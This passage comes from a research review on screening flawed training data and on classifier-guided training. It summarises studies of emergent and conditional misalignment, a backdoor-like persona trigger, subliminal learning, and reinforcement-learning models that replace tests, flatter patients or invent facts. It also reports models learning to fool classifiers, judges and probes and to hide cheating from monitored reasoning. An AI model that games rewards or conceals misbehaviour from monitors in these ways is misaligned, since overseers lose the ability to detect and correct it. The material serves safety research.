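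Kaplan avoided the last problem by comparing each model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers. The training data were 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of answers that were subtly harmful ranged from none to all. Kaplan then tested whether the models would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than their work required. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this reasoning switched on and off. The last column of the table shows how far the model's activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement in the model trained only on harmful answers.

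| Harmful share | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 100% |

The models showed a clear threshold somewhere between the 75% and 90% doses of harmful data when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off they got worse steadily, closer to proportional harm. At the 75% dose, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four-fifths of the change. The harmful data had altered the models well below the apparent threshold, and a company that later switched off reasoning to save money would expose the hidden harm.

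The experiment is less useful for the much smaller doses that a developer who screens data needs to know about. With reasoning on, Kaplan found no change at 1%, 5% or 7.5%. With reasoning off, the lowest reported dose is 25%, and even there the fall was too small for the test to detect reliably. The internal shift towards power-seeking was about zero at 7.5%. Another internal measure, for harmlessness, had moved 23% of the way at a dose of 7.5% and 54% at a dose of 25%. That would fit an effect that rises steeply at low doses, but this measure was also the noisiest.

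Less formal tests with the same medical data, on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, suggest that internal changes begin at lower doses. When 5% of the questions had harmful answers, the activations moved 28% of the way to those of a fully harmful model. Judges rarely flagged the models' answers until the dose reached 50%, even with questions selected to expose the problem. These internal results are hard to compare with Kaplan's, because the Llama tests counted any change in the activations, while Kaplan measured movement in the direction of particular traits. Part of the early movement may be ordinary variation, since Kaplan found that two training runs on identical data could differ by about 20% of the full shift. Internal measures can also respond to harmless changes. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice alone moved its power-seeking measure about twice as far as adding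 harmful answers then did.

### Harm that appears only with the right prompt

The best evidence that harm rises steeply with the first few bad examples comes from tests that resemble the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, even when 90% of the data were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string.

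| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Most of the harm was present when insecure code made up 20% of the training data. Using 4.5 times as much raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by only about an eighth. Models trained on a mix with just 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers. Results varied a lot between questions, and on some the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell.

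Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and it isn't specific to code. They trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Further training on good data helps, but it may not remove the problem entirely. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues realigned a misaligned model with a few hundred benign examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, after which GPT-4o passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction, ten times the rate without the instruction.

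These results make the threshold in other studies look less reassuring. Standard questions have little in common with the bad examples, so they may show harm only after it has spread to prompts unlike those examples. A cautious developer would assume that the first few missed examples increase harm steeply on prompts that resemble them and more gradually on other prompts. This is still an extrapolation, because a 5% share of bad examples is about eleven times the 0.45% that the cutoff at 1/11 leaves in the invented dataset.

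### Changes too small for the tests

Many behavioural tests couldn't detect a small amount of harm. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Repeating one question many times doesn't produce independent replies, since answers to the same question tend to be similar. The test that Betley and colleagues introduced, which Ouyang and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues also used, has eight main questions. It works well for large effects, but finding no increase in misalignment at low doses on such a test is weak evidence that there was no harm.

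Averaging over different kinds of behaviour makes this worse. In an early trial, Kaplan's overall score across seven aspects of alignment did not change, although two of them clearly did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, and it scores eight behaviours separately on 3,202 test items instead of using a single rate. A developer who screens for sycophancy should therefore measure sycophancy directly, at several known doses, rather than rely on a general misalignment score.

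### Numbers rather than shares

The studies of mixtures describe flawed data as a share of the whole, but the absolute number of flawed examples may matter more. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Souly and colleagues (2025) on deliberate poisoning of training data. They found that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, even though larger models train on more data.

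If the same holds for ordinary flawed examples, classifiers have to improve as datasets grow. Suppose the invented dataset were ten times as large, with 20,000 flawed examples. A classifier with 78% recall would miss 4,400 of them. To miss only 440, it would need 97.8% recall. The comparison with poisoning may be too pessimistic, because an attacker designs poisoned examples to reinforce one another, while accidental flaws may have little in common.

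A small set of examples with a shared feature can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 (about 3% of the data) in which the assistant's answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Most of the 90 would look harmless to a classifier, and their prompts all ask for the same unusual format. After seven passes through the data, when a prompt asked for that format, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

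Training data can do harm even when no example is visibly flawed. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from another model's harmless-looking text. Askin and colleagues made a copy of Llama-3.1-8B misaligned, had it respond to benign prompts, and used a strict judge to remove misaligned responses. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Its average rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 57.6%, compared with 83.3% for the model that wrote the data. When the training text was answers to maths problems, the rate was 25.6%. Screening each example can't prevent this, so developers who train one model on another's output need to check the other model's behaviour as well as its text.

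### Selective gradient masking

If the first few missed examples do most of the harm, a developer can look for a better classifier or try to reduce the influence of each miss. Halving that influence would not be enough in that case, but dividing it by a hundred would be. Gradient routing is meant to achieve the larger reduction. It directs what the model learns from flagged examples into a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. The developer hopes that this part will also take up most of what the model learns from flawed examples that nobody flagged.

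Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, found that gradient routing beat filtering when few of the unwanted examples had labels. They also compared it with a design that sends each example through only one of several separate modules. In that design, the module for unwanted material couldn't learn anything from the unlabelled examples because it didn't process them.

Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking, in December 2025. In each layer, they set aside a few attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and a few of the other internal units. They then split the training data into examples that a classifier confidently flags, examples it confidently marks as clean, and everything else. An example's gradient is the set of parameter changes that would make the model predict the example better, and each group's gradients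 update a different part of the model.

| Data | Parts used for prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Whole model | Set-aside part only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Whole model | Whole model |
| Confidently clean | Everything except the set-aside part | Everything except the set-aside part |

For flagged examples, the method calculates the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero outside the set-aside part. Training on examples confidently classified as clean teaches the rest of the model to work without that part. After training, the developer sets the set-aside part's parameters to zero.

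Missed examples are in the unlabelled group, so nothing forces them to update a particular part of the model. But by the time the model trains on them, the set-aside part is already good at predicting similar text, and strengthening it further is the easiest way to improve the model's predictions. Shilov and colleagues checked this by turning off the masking and measuring the gradients of test examples. The unwanted examples mostly changed the set-aside part, while the others mostly changed the rest of the model.

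### Spanish stories and biology articles

The first experiment trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The set-aside part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 internal units in each layer. Shilov and colleagues left varying shares of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some of it.

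With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a little Spanish text got through, as expected from a steep start. With masking, it improved much more slowly as more Spanish text was missed. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained on perfectly filtered data. Its English was a little worse, about as good as the ordinary filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

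Shilov and colleagues also worked out that, with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or about 0.7% of them. This leakage, which is 100% by definition for filtering, stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

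If leakage were equally low in the invented dataset, the 440 missed examples would have as much influence as 2 to 9 flawed examples normally do. Under the steep start, they would do about 2 to 9% of the harm of all 2,000 flawed examples, compared with 86% after the cutoff alone. Nobody has shown that leakage would be this low for bad character, but the possibility makes the method attractive when harm starts steeply.

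The second experiment was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They relied on Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no artificial errors, but some biology was still missed because many articles on other subjects contain it. They compared masking against a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

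At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter had removed. However, an ordinary model could reach the same level of general knowledge with about 5 or 6% less computation.

The removal was fairly durable. Fine-tuning on a mix of biology and other articles restored the masked model's biology knowledge to normal after 92 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million. Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning came from being slightly worse in general. In the later stages of fine-tuning, it relearned biology at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model with equally poor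 general knowledge.

These models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured only how well they predicted text. The experiments also dealt only with knowledge, not with habits such as dishonesty.

### Applying the method to cheating

Ward and colleagues have since extended the idea from knowledge to behaviour with a version called GRAFT, which adds two small sets of neurons to every layer of an otherwise frozen model. Flagged examples update only one set, which the developer later deletes, and most other examples update both. In reinforcement learning, flagged rollouts keep their full reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating from the classifier.

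GRAFT reduced cheating to 1.6% of attempts in the arithmetic game where penalties had led the model to cheat in a way the classifier couldn't detect. The model had cheated in 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning began, and in up to 38% before the deletion. After the deletion, it also solved more problems honestly. The model was already earning rewards with a trick the classifier recognised, so training put little pressure on it to find others.

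Another experiment tested low recall directly. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which showed cheating, and labelled a random 20% of the cheating records. They then gave each model 99 new tasks and explicitly told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and one trained with the same extra neurons as GRAFT but no routing cheated on about 80%.

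This doesn't make GRAFT better than a perfect filter for ordinary use. A model that ignores an explicit instruction may not be what a developer wants. Without that instruction, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, though one exception was a filter that removed only the labelled 20%. Each method had just one training run.

In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, Ward and colleagues reduced the share of recognisable cheating that the classifier flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT led to less cheating than penalties did at every level, and it often cut cheating substantially even when only 10% was flagged. But the GRAFT models were often worse at the intended task. If a model always cheats during training, it produces no honest attempts to learn from, and some useful skills may end up in the neurons that the developer deletes.

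One of the toy tasks rewarded the model for adding flattering words such as "wonderful" and "lovely" to its answers, the closest any of these experiments came to sycophancy. Deception and realistic flattery remain untested. They may be harder to isolate, because the method works only if what the model learns from flagged examples carries over to the ones the classifier missed.

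## What happens when the classifier's errors follow a pattern

The damage from missed examples depends on how many there are and how much they have in common. Random misses contain a mix of flaws that push the model in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. Misses that follow a pattern push the model in the same direction, and no policy based on the score alone can correct them, because they score like clean examples. The pattern doesn't change in a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model can move towards whatever the classifier misses. In the closest direct comparison of soft and hard action, neither penalties nor discarding reliably prevented this.

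### Why random misses partly cancel

Training on an example moves the model's parameters a small step in some direction. Suppose $n$ missed examples each produce a step of length 1, and let $\rho$ be the average similarity between two of these steps, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The combined step has length

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

The combined step from the 440 missed examples in the invented dataset would have length 21 if the examples had nothing in common, and 440 if they were copies of one another.

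Real cases fall in between. Suppose the classifier misses 440 examples at random, 20 from each of 22 kinds of flaw. Two examples of the same kind have a similarity of 0.5, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.01, since all of them show bad character. The combined step then has length 80. If the classifier instead catches 21 kinds well and all 440 misses are of the last kind, the length is 311, nearly four times as much. The formula describes a single step from one starting point, so it is only a rough guide to a whole training run.

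Random errors also do harm. Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost much of its effect when they flipped labels at random, because the medical passages that got through had a lot in common with the ones removed.

### Errors that the score doesn't show

Every policy so far for handling a single example depends only on that example's score. Two examples with the same score therefore get the same weight, the same chance of review and the same penalty, whatever function of the score the developer chooses.

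Calibration doesn't solve this. In the invented dataset, 90,000 examples score 0.001, and 90 of them are flawed, as the score implies. But suppose 80 of those 90 come from a set of 100 conversations in which the assistant flatters a patient while reassuring them about a symptom. The true probability of a flaw in that set is 80%, but their scores are still 0.001. Discarding the 100 conversations would add 780 points, more than reviewing the entire 0.40 group perfectly would.

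None of the score-based policies catches the flawed examples. The weight $1-p$ removes the equivalent of 0.08 examples out of the 80. The strict cutoff of 0.01 keeps them all, and even the wide review band for a cheap model reviewer misses them because it starts at 0.005. A flip rate for preference pairs is no better, because a single number for the whole dataset doesn't show which pairs are wrong. When the flips were targeted, rDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO even with exactly the right rate.

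A random audit of 1,000 passed examples has a 56% chance of including at least one of the 80, but only a 20% chance of including at least two, the fewest that could suggest a pattern. Checking calibration within medical conversations alone would reveal the problem quickly, but this check uses information the score doesn't contain, and the developer has to think of doing it.

### One round of selection or many

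The amount of flawed data that a classifier misses in a fixed set of demonstrations stays the same during training. In reinforcement learning, however, a flaw that earns reward and escapes the classifier becomes more common in the next batch.

A small calculation shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are flawed, and the reward makes flawed responses twice as likely as clean ones to be reinforced. Two classifiers each catch 78% of flawed responses and flag no clean ones, and the developer discards what they flag. The first misses 22% of every kind of flaw at random. The second catches all of the common kinds, which make up 78% of the flaws, and none of the rest. After each round, the model produces each kind of response in the same proportion as among the responses that survived.

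| Round | Flawed responses, random misses | Flawed responses, patterned misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 12.6% |

The two classifiers look identical after one round. With random misses, the reward doubles each flawed response's advantage and the classifier then cuts that to 22% of its value, so flaws shrink by more than half every time. With patterned misses, the classifier catches none of the surviving kind of flaw, which roughly doubles. By then the second classifier's recall has dropped from 78% to zero, although nobody changed the classifier.

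The two situations can overlap. A developer who generates demonstrations with the current model, screens them, trains on those that pass and repeats is running a slow version of reinforcement learning. Each dataset is fixed during training, but the newly trained model then generates the next one.

### Soft and hard action compared

Wong and colleagues published the closest direct test of soft against hard action in November 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, each with a loophole: the coding problems whose tests the model can replace, the medical chat that partly rewards agreement with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and writing one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The model answered without written reasoning. Each treatment ran with ten random seeds for 400 training steps (200 for biographies), compared with three seeds and 200 steps in the December 2025 benchmark.

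Most of the comparison was done in the coding setting, with three ways of using the score. A proportional penalty multiplies a fixed number of points by the score. A cutoff penalty subtracts the full number of points if the score is above the cutoff and nothing if it is below. Discarding removes a flagged rollout from both the group average and the update. For a probe with a cutoff of 0.48 and a penalty of 3 points (equal to the reward for a correct solution), they work as follows.

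| Treatment | Rollout scored 0.30 | Rollout scored 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Cutoff penalty | 0 | −3 |
| Discarding | Kept | Removed |

Wong and colleagues had to adjust the judge's scores before using them as proportional penalties. The judge's cutoff was only 3 out of 10, so they stretched the scale to make a score of 3 count as one half.

The classifier's contribution to the reward is measured as the average penalty in the first 20 steps divided by the average remaining reward. The proportional penalty gives the most signal, since nearly every response loses some reward, and discarding gives the least. A run failed if cheating responses came to outnumber correct ones or if the model's answers degenerated (fewer than about 6% correct).

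More signal went with fewer failed runs (correlation −0.65). It also went with more adaptation to the probe, meaning that the model learned to satisfy the classifier without improving. That correlation was weaker (magnitude 0.24) but still statistically significant. I wouldn't have guessed that replacing a cutoff with a smooth penalty adds to this risk. It does so because every response's reward then depends on the classifier, including the many responses that a cutoff would leave alone.

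### Penalty size and recall

Penalties equal to half the reward for a correct solution did nothing to stop the model from cheating, and neither did penalties from a classifier with very low recall. In those runs, the model could keep cheating without adapting to the classifier, because the penalties were too small or too rare to outweigh the reward from cheating.

Calculating what would deter cheating gives about the same answer. Before any penalty, an honest attempt at these problems earned about 1.55 points and a successful cheat earned 3.5, an advantage of 1.95. A penalty removes that advantage if it exceeds 1.95 divided by recall minus the false-alarm rate, that is, 1.95 / (recall − false-alarm rate). Wong and colleagues tested the probe at three cutoffs.

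| Probe cutoff | Recall | False alarms | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 |

The standard penalty of 3 is too small at all three cutoffs, and most runs with it did learn to cheat. Doubling it to 6 is enough at the two lower cutoffs, provided that recall holds up. The lowest cutoff is the best deterrent here despite flagging two in five honest responses. (The cutoffs were meant to produce false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10%, as they had on the probe's own validation data. On coding rollouts the real rates at the two lower cutoffs were two to four times as high.)

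But when the proportional penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated. The average penalty was then close to the reward for solving the problem, so solving it brought little net gain. For example, a correct solution that the classifier scored 0.60 would earn 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1 points, while a useless answer scored 0.05 would earn 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Wong and colleagues count this degeneration as another way of satisfying the classifier. It occurred in only 12 of the 670 runs overall, all in the coding setting.

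### What discarding did and didn't prevent

With the probe, discarding completely prevented the model's internal representations from adapting to the classifier. This makes sense, because a discarded rollout gives the model no direct information about what the classifier flags. In some runs the model still learned to cheat, because the probe had missed certain cheats from the start and those kept their full reward, as in the calculation with patterned misses. With the judge, discarding had no benefit over penalties.

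Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard every cheating rollout, cheating still emerged in four of ten seeds. As in the earlier benchmark, failed attempts to replace the tests didn't count as cheating, and neither did correct solutions that also replaced them. Both therefore stayed in training and made replacing the tests more common.

I think this is the most instructive result in the study. The classifier applied its definition correctly, but the definition itself caused the pattern in what it missed. A developer who screens for lies but defines a lie as a false statement would also miss true but misleading statements. A noisier classifier with many false alarms might do better because it would probably remove some of the related behaviour too, which is why Wong and colleagues combined discarding with a low cutoff in their later experiments.

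### Random errors against real ones

The clearest evidence about patterns in the errors comes from the artificial classifiers, whose errors were random and so gave the model no pattern to learn. They suppressed cheating at least as well as the real probe and judge, and the model ended up at least as good at programming.

The deterrence formula depends on recall minus the false alarm rate. Before training, that difference was 0.40 for the artificial classifier that was right 70% of the time, 0.41 for the probe and 0.64 for the judge (Qwen3 235B, a large open model). The judge should therefore have been much the strongest of the three, but it wasn't. Its accuracy on cheating responses fell by 43% during training in the three seeds that Wong and colleagues examined most closely.

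The judges' accuracy before training also failed to predict which would do better. Qwen3 235B and another large model, GLM 5.1, caught 67.3% and 67.0% of cheats on a fixed test set, and GLM 5.1 had slightly more false alarms. The small model solved 12.7% of test problems after training against Qwen3 235B. After training against GLM 5.1, it solved 19.4% and cheated less. More capable judges generally seemed harder for the model to satisfy without improving, though Wong and colleagues want more judges tested before they rely on this. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped one and hurt the other.

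Using several judges may not solve this problem, because their mistakes can overlap. Three judges that played no part in training also lost accuracy, by 30 to 34%, on rollouts from the runs trained against Qwen3 235B. Averaging their scores would have helped less than if their errors had been independent. Wong and colleagues note that the judges may simply have been too weak or badly prompted.

Probes trained on the actual loophole did better. Wong and colleagues collected cheating responses from three earlier runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated those runs with the probe in place. No run learned to cheat, and the model didn't adapt to the probe, but few developers could afford to run everything twice. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the model adapted to it about as much as to the ordinary probe.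 A classifier that fits one run closely can apparently fit the next one less well, even when the task, the model and the loophole are the same.

### Sycophantic doctors and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve the classifiers for the other two settings. They lowered the cutoffs, replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and, where the classifier was a probe, discarded flagged outputs instead of penalizing them. Easier problems reduce the incentive to cheat because honest work earns more reward when the model can do it. In the coding setting, only 60% of runs without a classifier learned to cheat on the easier problems, compared with all runs on the hard ones.

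In the medical chat, both improved classifiers reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, whereas the ordinary probe had not reduced it. Compared with no classifier, the improved probe lowered the sycophancy rate by 22.4 percentage points but also lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points. The judge lowered the sycophancy rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. These are the best results so far for a character trait, although the sycophancy was of one narrow and easily labelled kind.

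The biographies were harder. Their reward adds up scores for detail, accuracy and writing quality, and the loophole is that detail counts twice. In the table, a detail score of 1 means 15 or more factual claims, and the accuracy score is the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supports.

| Training | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Loophole, no classifier | 0.96 | 0.11 |
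| Loophole, ordinary judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Without a classifier, the model filled its biographies with invented dates and places. The improved judge stopped this almost completely, cutting the rate of such biographies by 86.2 percentage points, but the model was still less accurate than one trained without the loophole. The improved probe cut the rate by only 9 points. With the probe, discarding and easier problems both made things slightly worse, so the advice to discard when using a probe doesn't always hold.

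In the abstract of an earlier version, Wong and colleagues reported that cheating fell from 70–100% of seeds to 0%. The November version claims a return to the levels before training for only some treatments, and adds that no treatment fully removed cheating without some loss of performance. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers built, with true labels available throughout. A developer screening for deception would have vaguer labels and a more capable model.

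### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related problem in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure from the training signal caused the change.

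If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent cheats rose from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to about 80. A classifier that relied on the reasoning to spot cheating could have caught at most 89% of it at first and 64% later, because it would have missed all the silent cheats. The model would have seemed to be improving to someone who watched only the reasoning, since openly discussed cheats became less common.

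Google avoids training against its monitors or "using monitor outputs as a training signal or intervention", according to a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Read literally, that rules out discarding flagged rollouts as well as penalising them. This is stricter than the advice of Wong and colleagues, who recommend discarding with probes and a low cutoff. The disagreement is partly about what the classifier is for. Google wants its monitors to remain useful for detecting misalignment, and a classifier that has shaped a model is poor evidence about that model afterwards. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by training with one classifier and holding back another for testing, as long as the two don't miss the same kinds of cases.

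### Traits chosen in advance

Fixed datasets don't adapt, but they can contain flaws that nobody thought to look for. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty or malice. A developer can screen a dataset by measuring how far its examples point along each direction, much as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. This method is limited because somebody has to choose the traits first.

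In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers with no harmful content to ordinary questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong answers to more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. Answers caused more misalignment the less the model had believed them before training.

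They then made the wrong answers more realistic by changing one fact at a time. They chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly preferred and created two datasets for each, both asserting the same false outcome. For the first, they instructed the model writing the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, their instructions described a coherent world in which that outcome was true. They removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers. Models trained on the first kind of dataset were more misaligned than those trained on the second for 11 of the 12 events. These models tended to keep representing the true outcome internally while stating the false one.

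Screening missed the difference.

- Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and GPT-4o as a judge of harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice, so they were working as intended.
- Eight persona vectors did respond. Both false versions scored higher than matched true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But they scored about the same as each other on every trait, so the vectors detected falsehood and gave no warning of which dataset would do more damage.

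A developer who discarded everything that looked false would have avoided both. That isn't always an option, because a correct update to an outdated fact also contradicts what the model believes. The harm here depends on how the example relates to the model, so a score for how bad the text is can't capture it. The same dataset might be nearly harmless for a model that found it credible.

Measuring the model during fine-tuning may catch more kinds of harmful data than measuring the data itself. Kaplan describes a monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built from four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested on three others, including risky financial advice. It distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. So a set of traits chosen in advance can generalise to unfamiliar data, at least when the data have fairly similar effects. The monitor detects significant change at about the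 time the model's answers become measurably misaligned, which is useful for stopping a run but too late for screening individual examples.

### Traits carried by clean text

Subliminal learning is the extreme case, because the text contains nothing for a classifier to find. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) followed a standard demonstration, fine-tuning a model to prefer a particular animal, such as dogs, and having it write short sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was in the wrong format or that mentioned the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, and it named that animal as its favourite more often.

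Other researchers have passed traits through code, mathematical reasoning and the choice of which response in a preference pair is better. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) did this with paraphrases that strict filters had checked for faithfulness to the original text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference, so the meaning of the text seemed to make no difference.

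The formula for combined steps suggests how this can happen. If 97,000 clean examples had nothing in common, their combined step would have length 311. An average similarity of 0.001 raises that to about 3,080, so the step is ten times as long, in a direction the examples share, even though no single example looks unusual. Lowering the cutoff or the weights can't help when every example is equally harmless on its own.

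Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether a different kind of score, data attribution, could help. It uses gradients to estimate how much each training example pushes a model towards a given behaviour, whatever the example is about. They tried three attribution methods on three small models, with three animals for each model.

The best method worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, where the 30% of sequences with the highest scores were enough to produce the whole effect, as were the top 10% of individual tokens. Training on low-scoring sequences brought the preference below its original level. The separation was weaker for elephants. For Olmo-3-7B, scores for whole sequences were nearly useless except with dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

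Scores for individual tokens were more reliable than scores for whole sequences, probably because a few important tokens are scattered across many sequences. Rathi and Radford found something similar for medical text, but here a developer can't identify the important tokens by reading them. The strongest signal came from tokens on which models with different animal preferences would have disagreed, and finding those tokens requires training the other models too.

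Attribution also has to start from a known behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues calculated their scores with a model that already preferred a particular animal, using questions whose answer was that animal. A developer who doesn't suspect a trait wouldn't know what to ask. The risk seems narrower than it first appears, since the evidence for subliminal learning comes mainly from pairs of models with the same starting point, and results across different models are mixed. But developers often do train a model on text from its own earlier versions.
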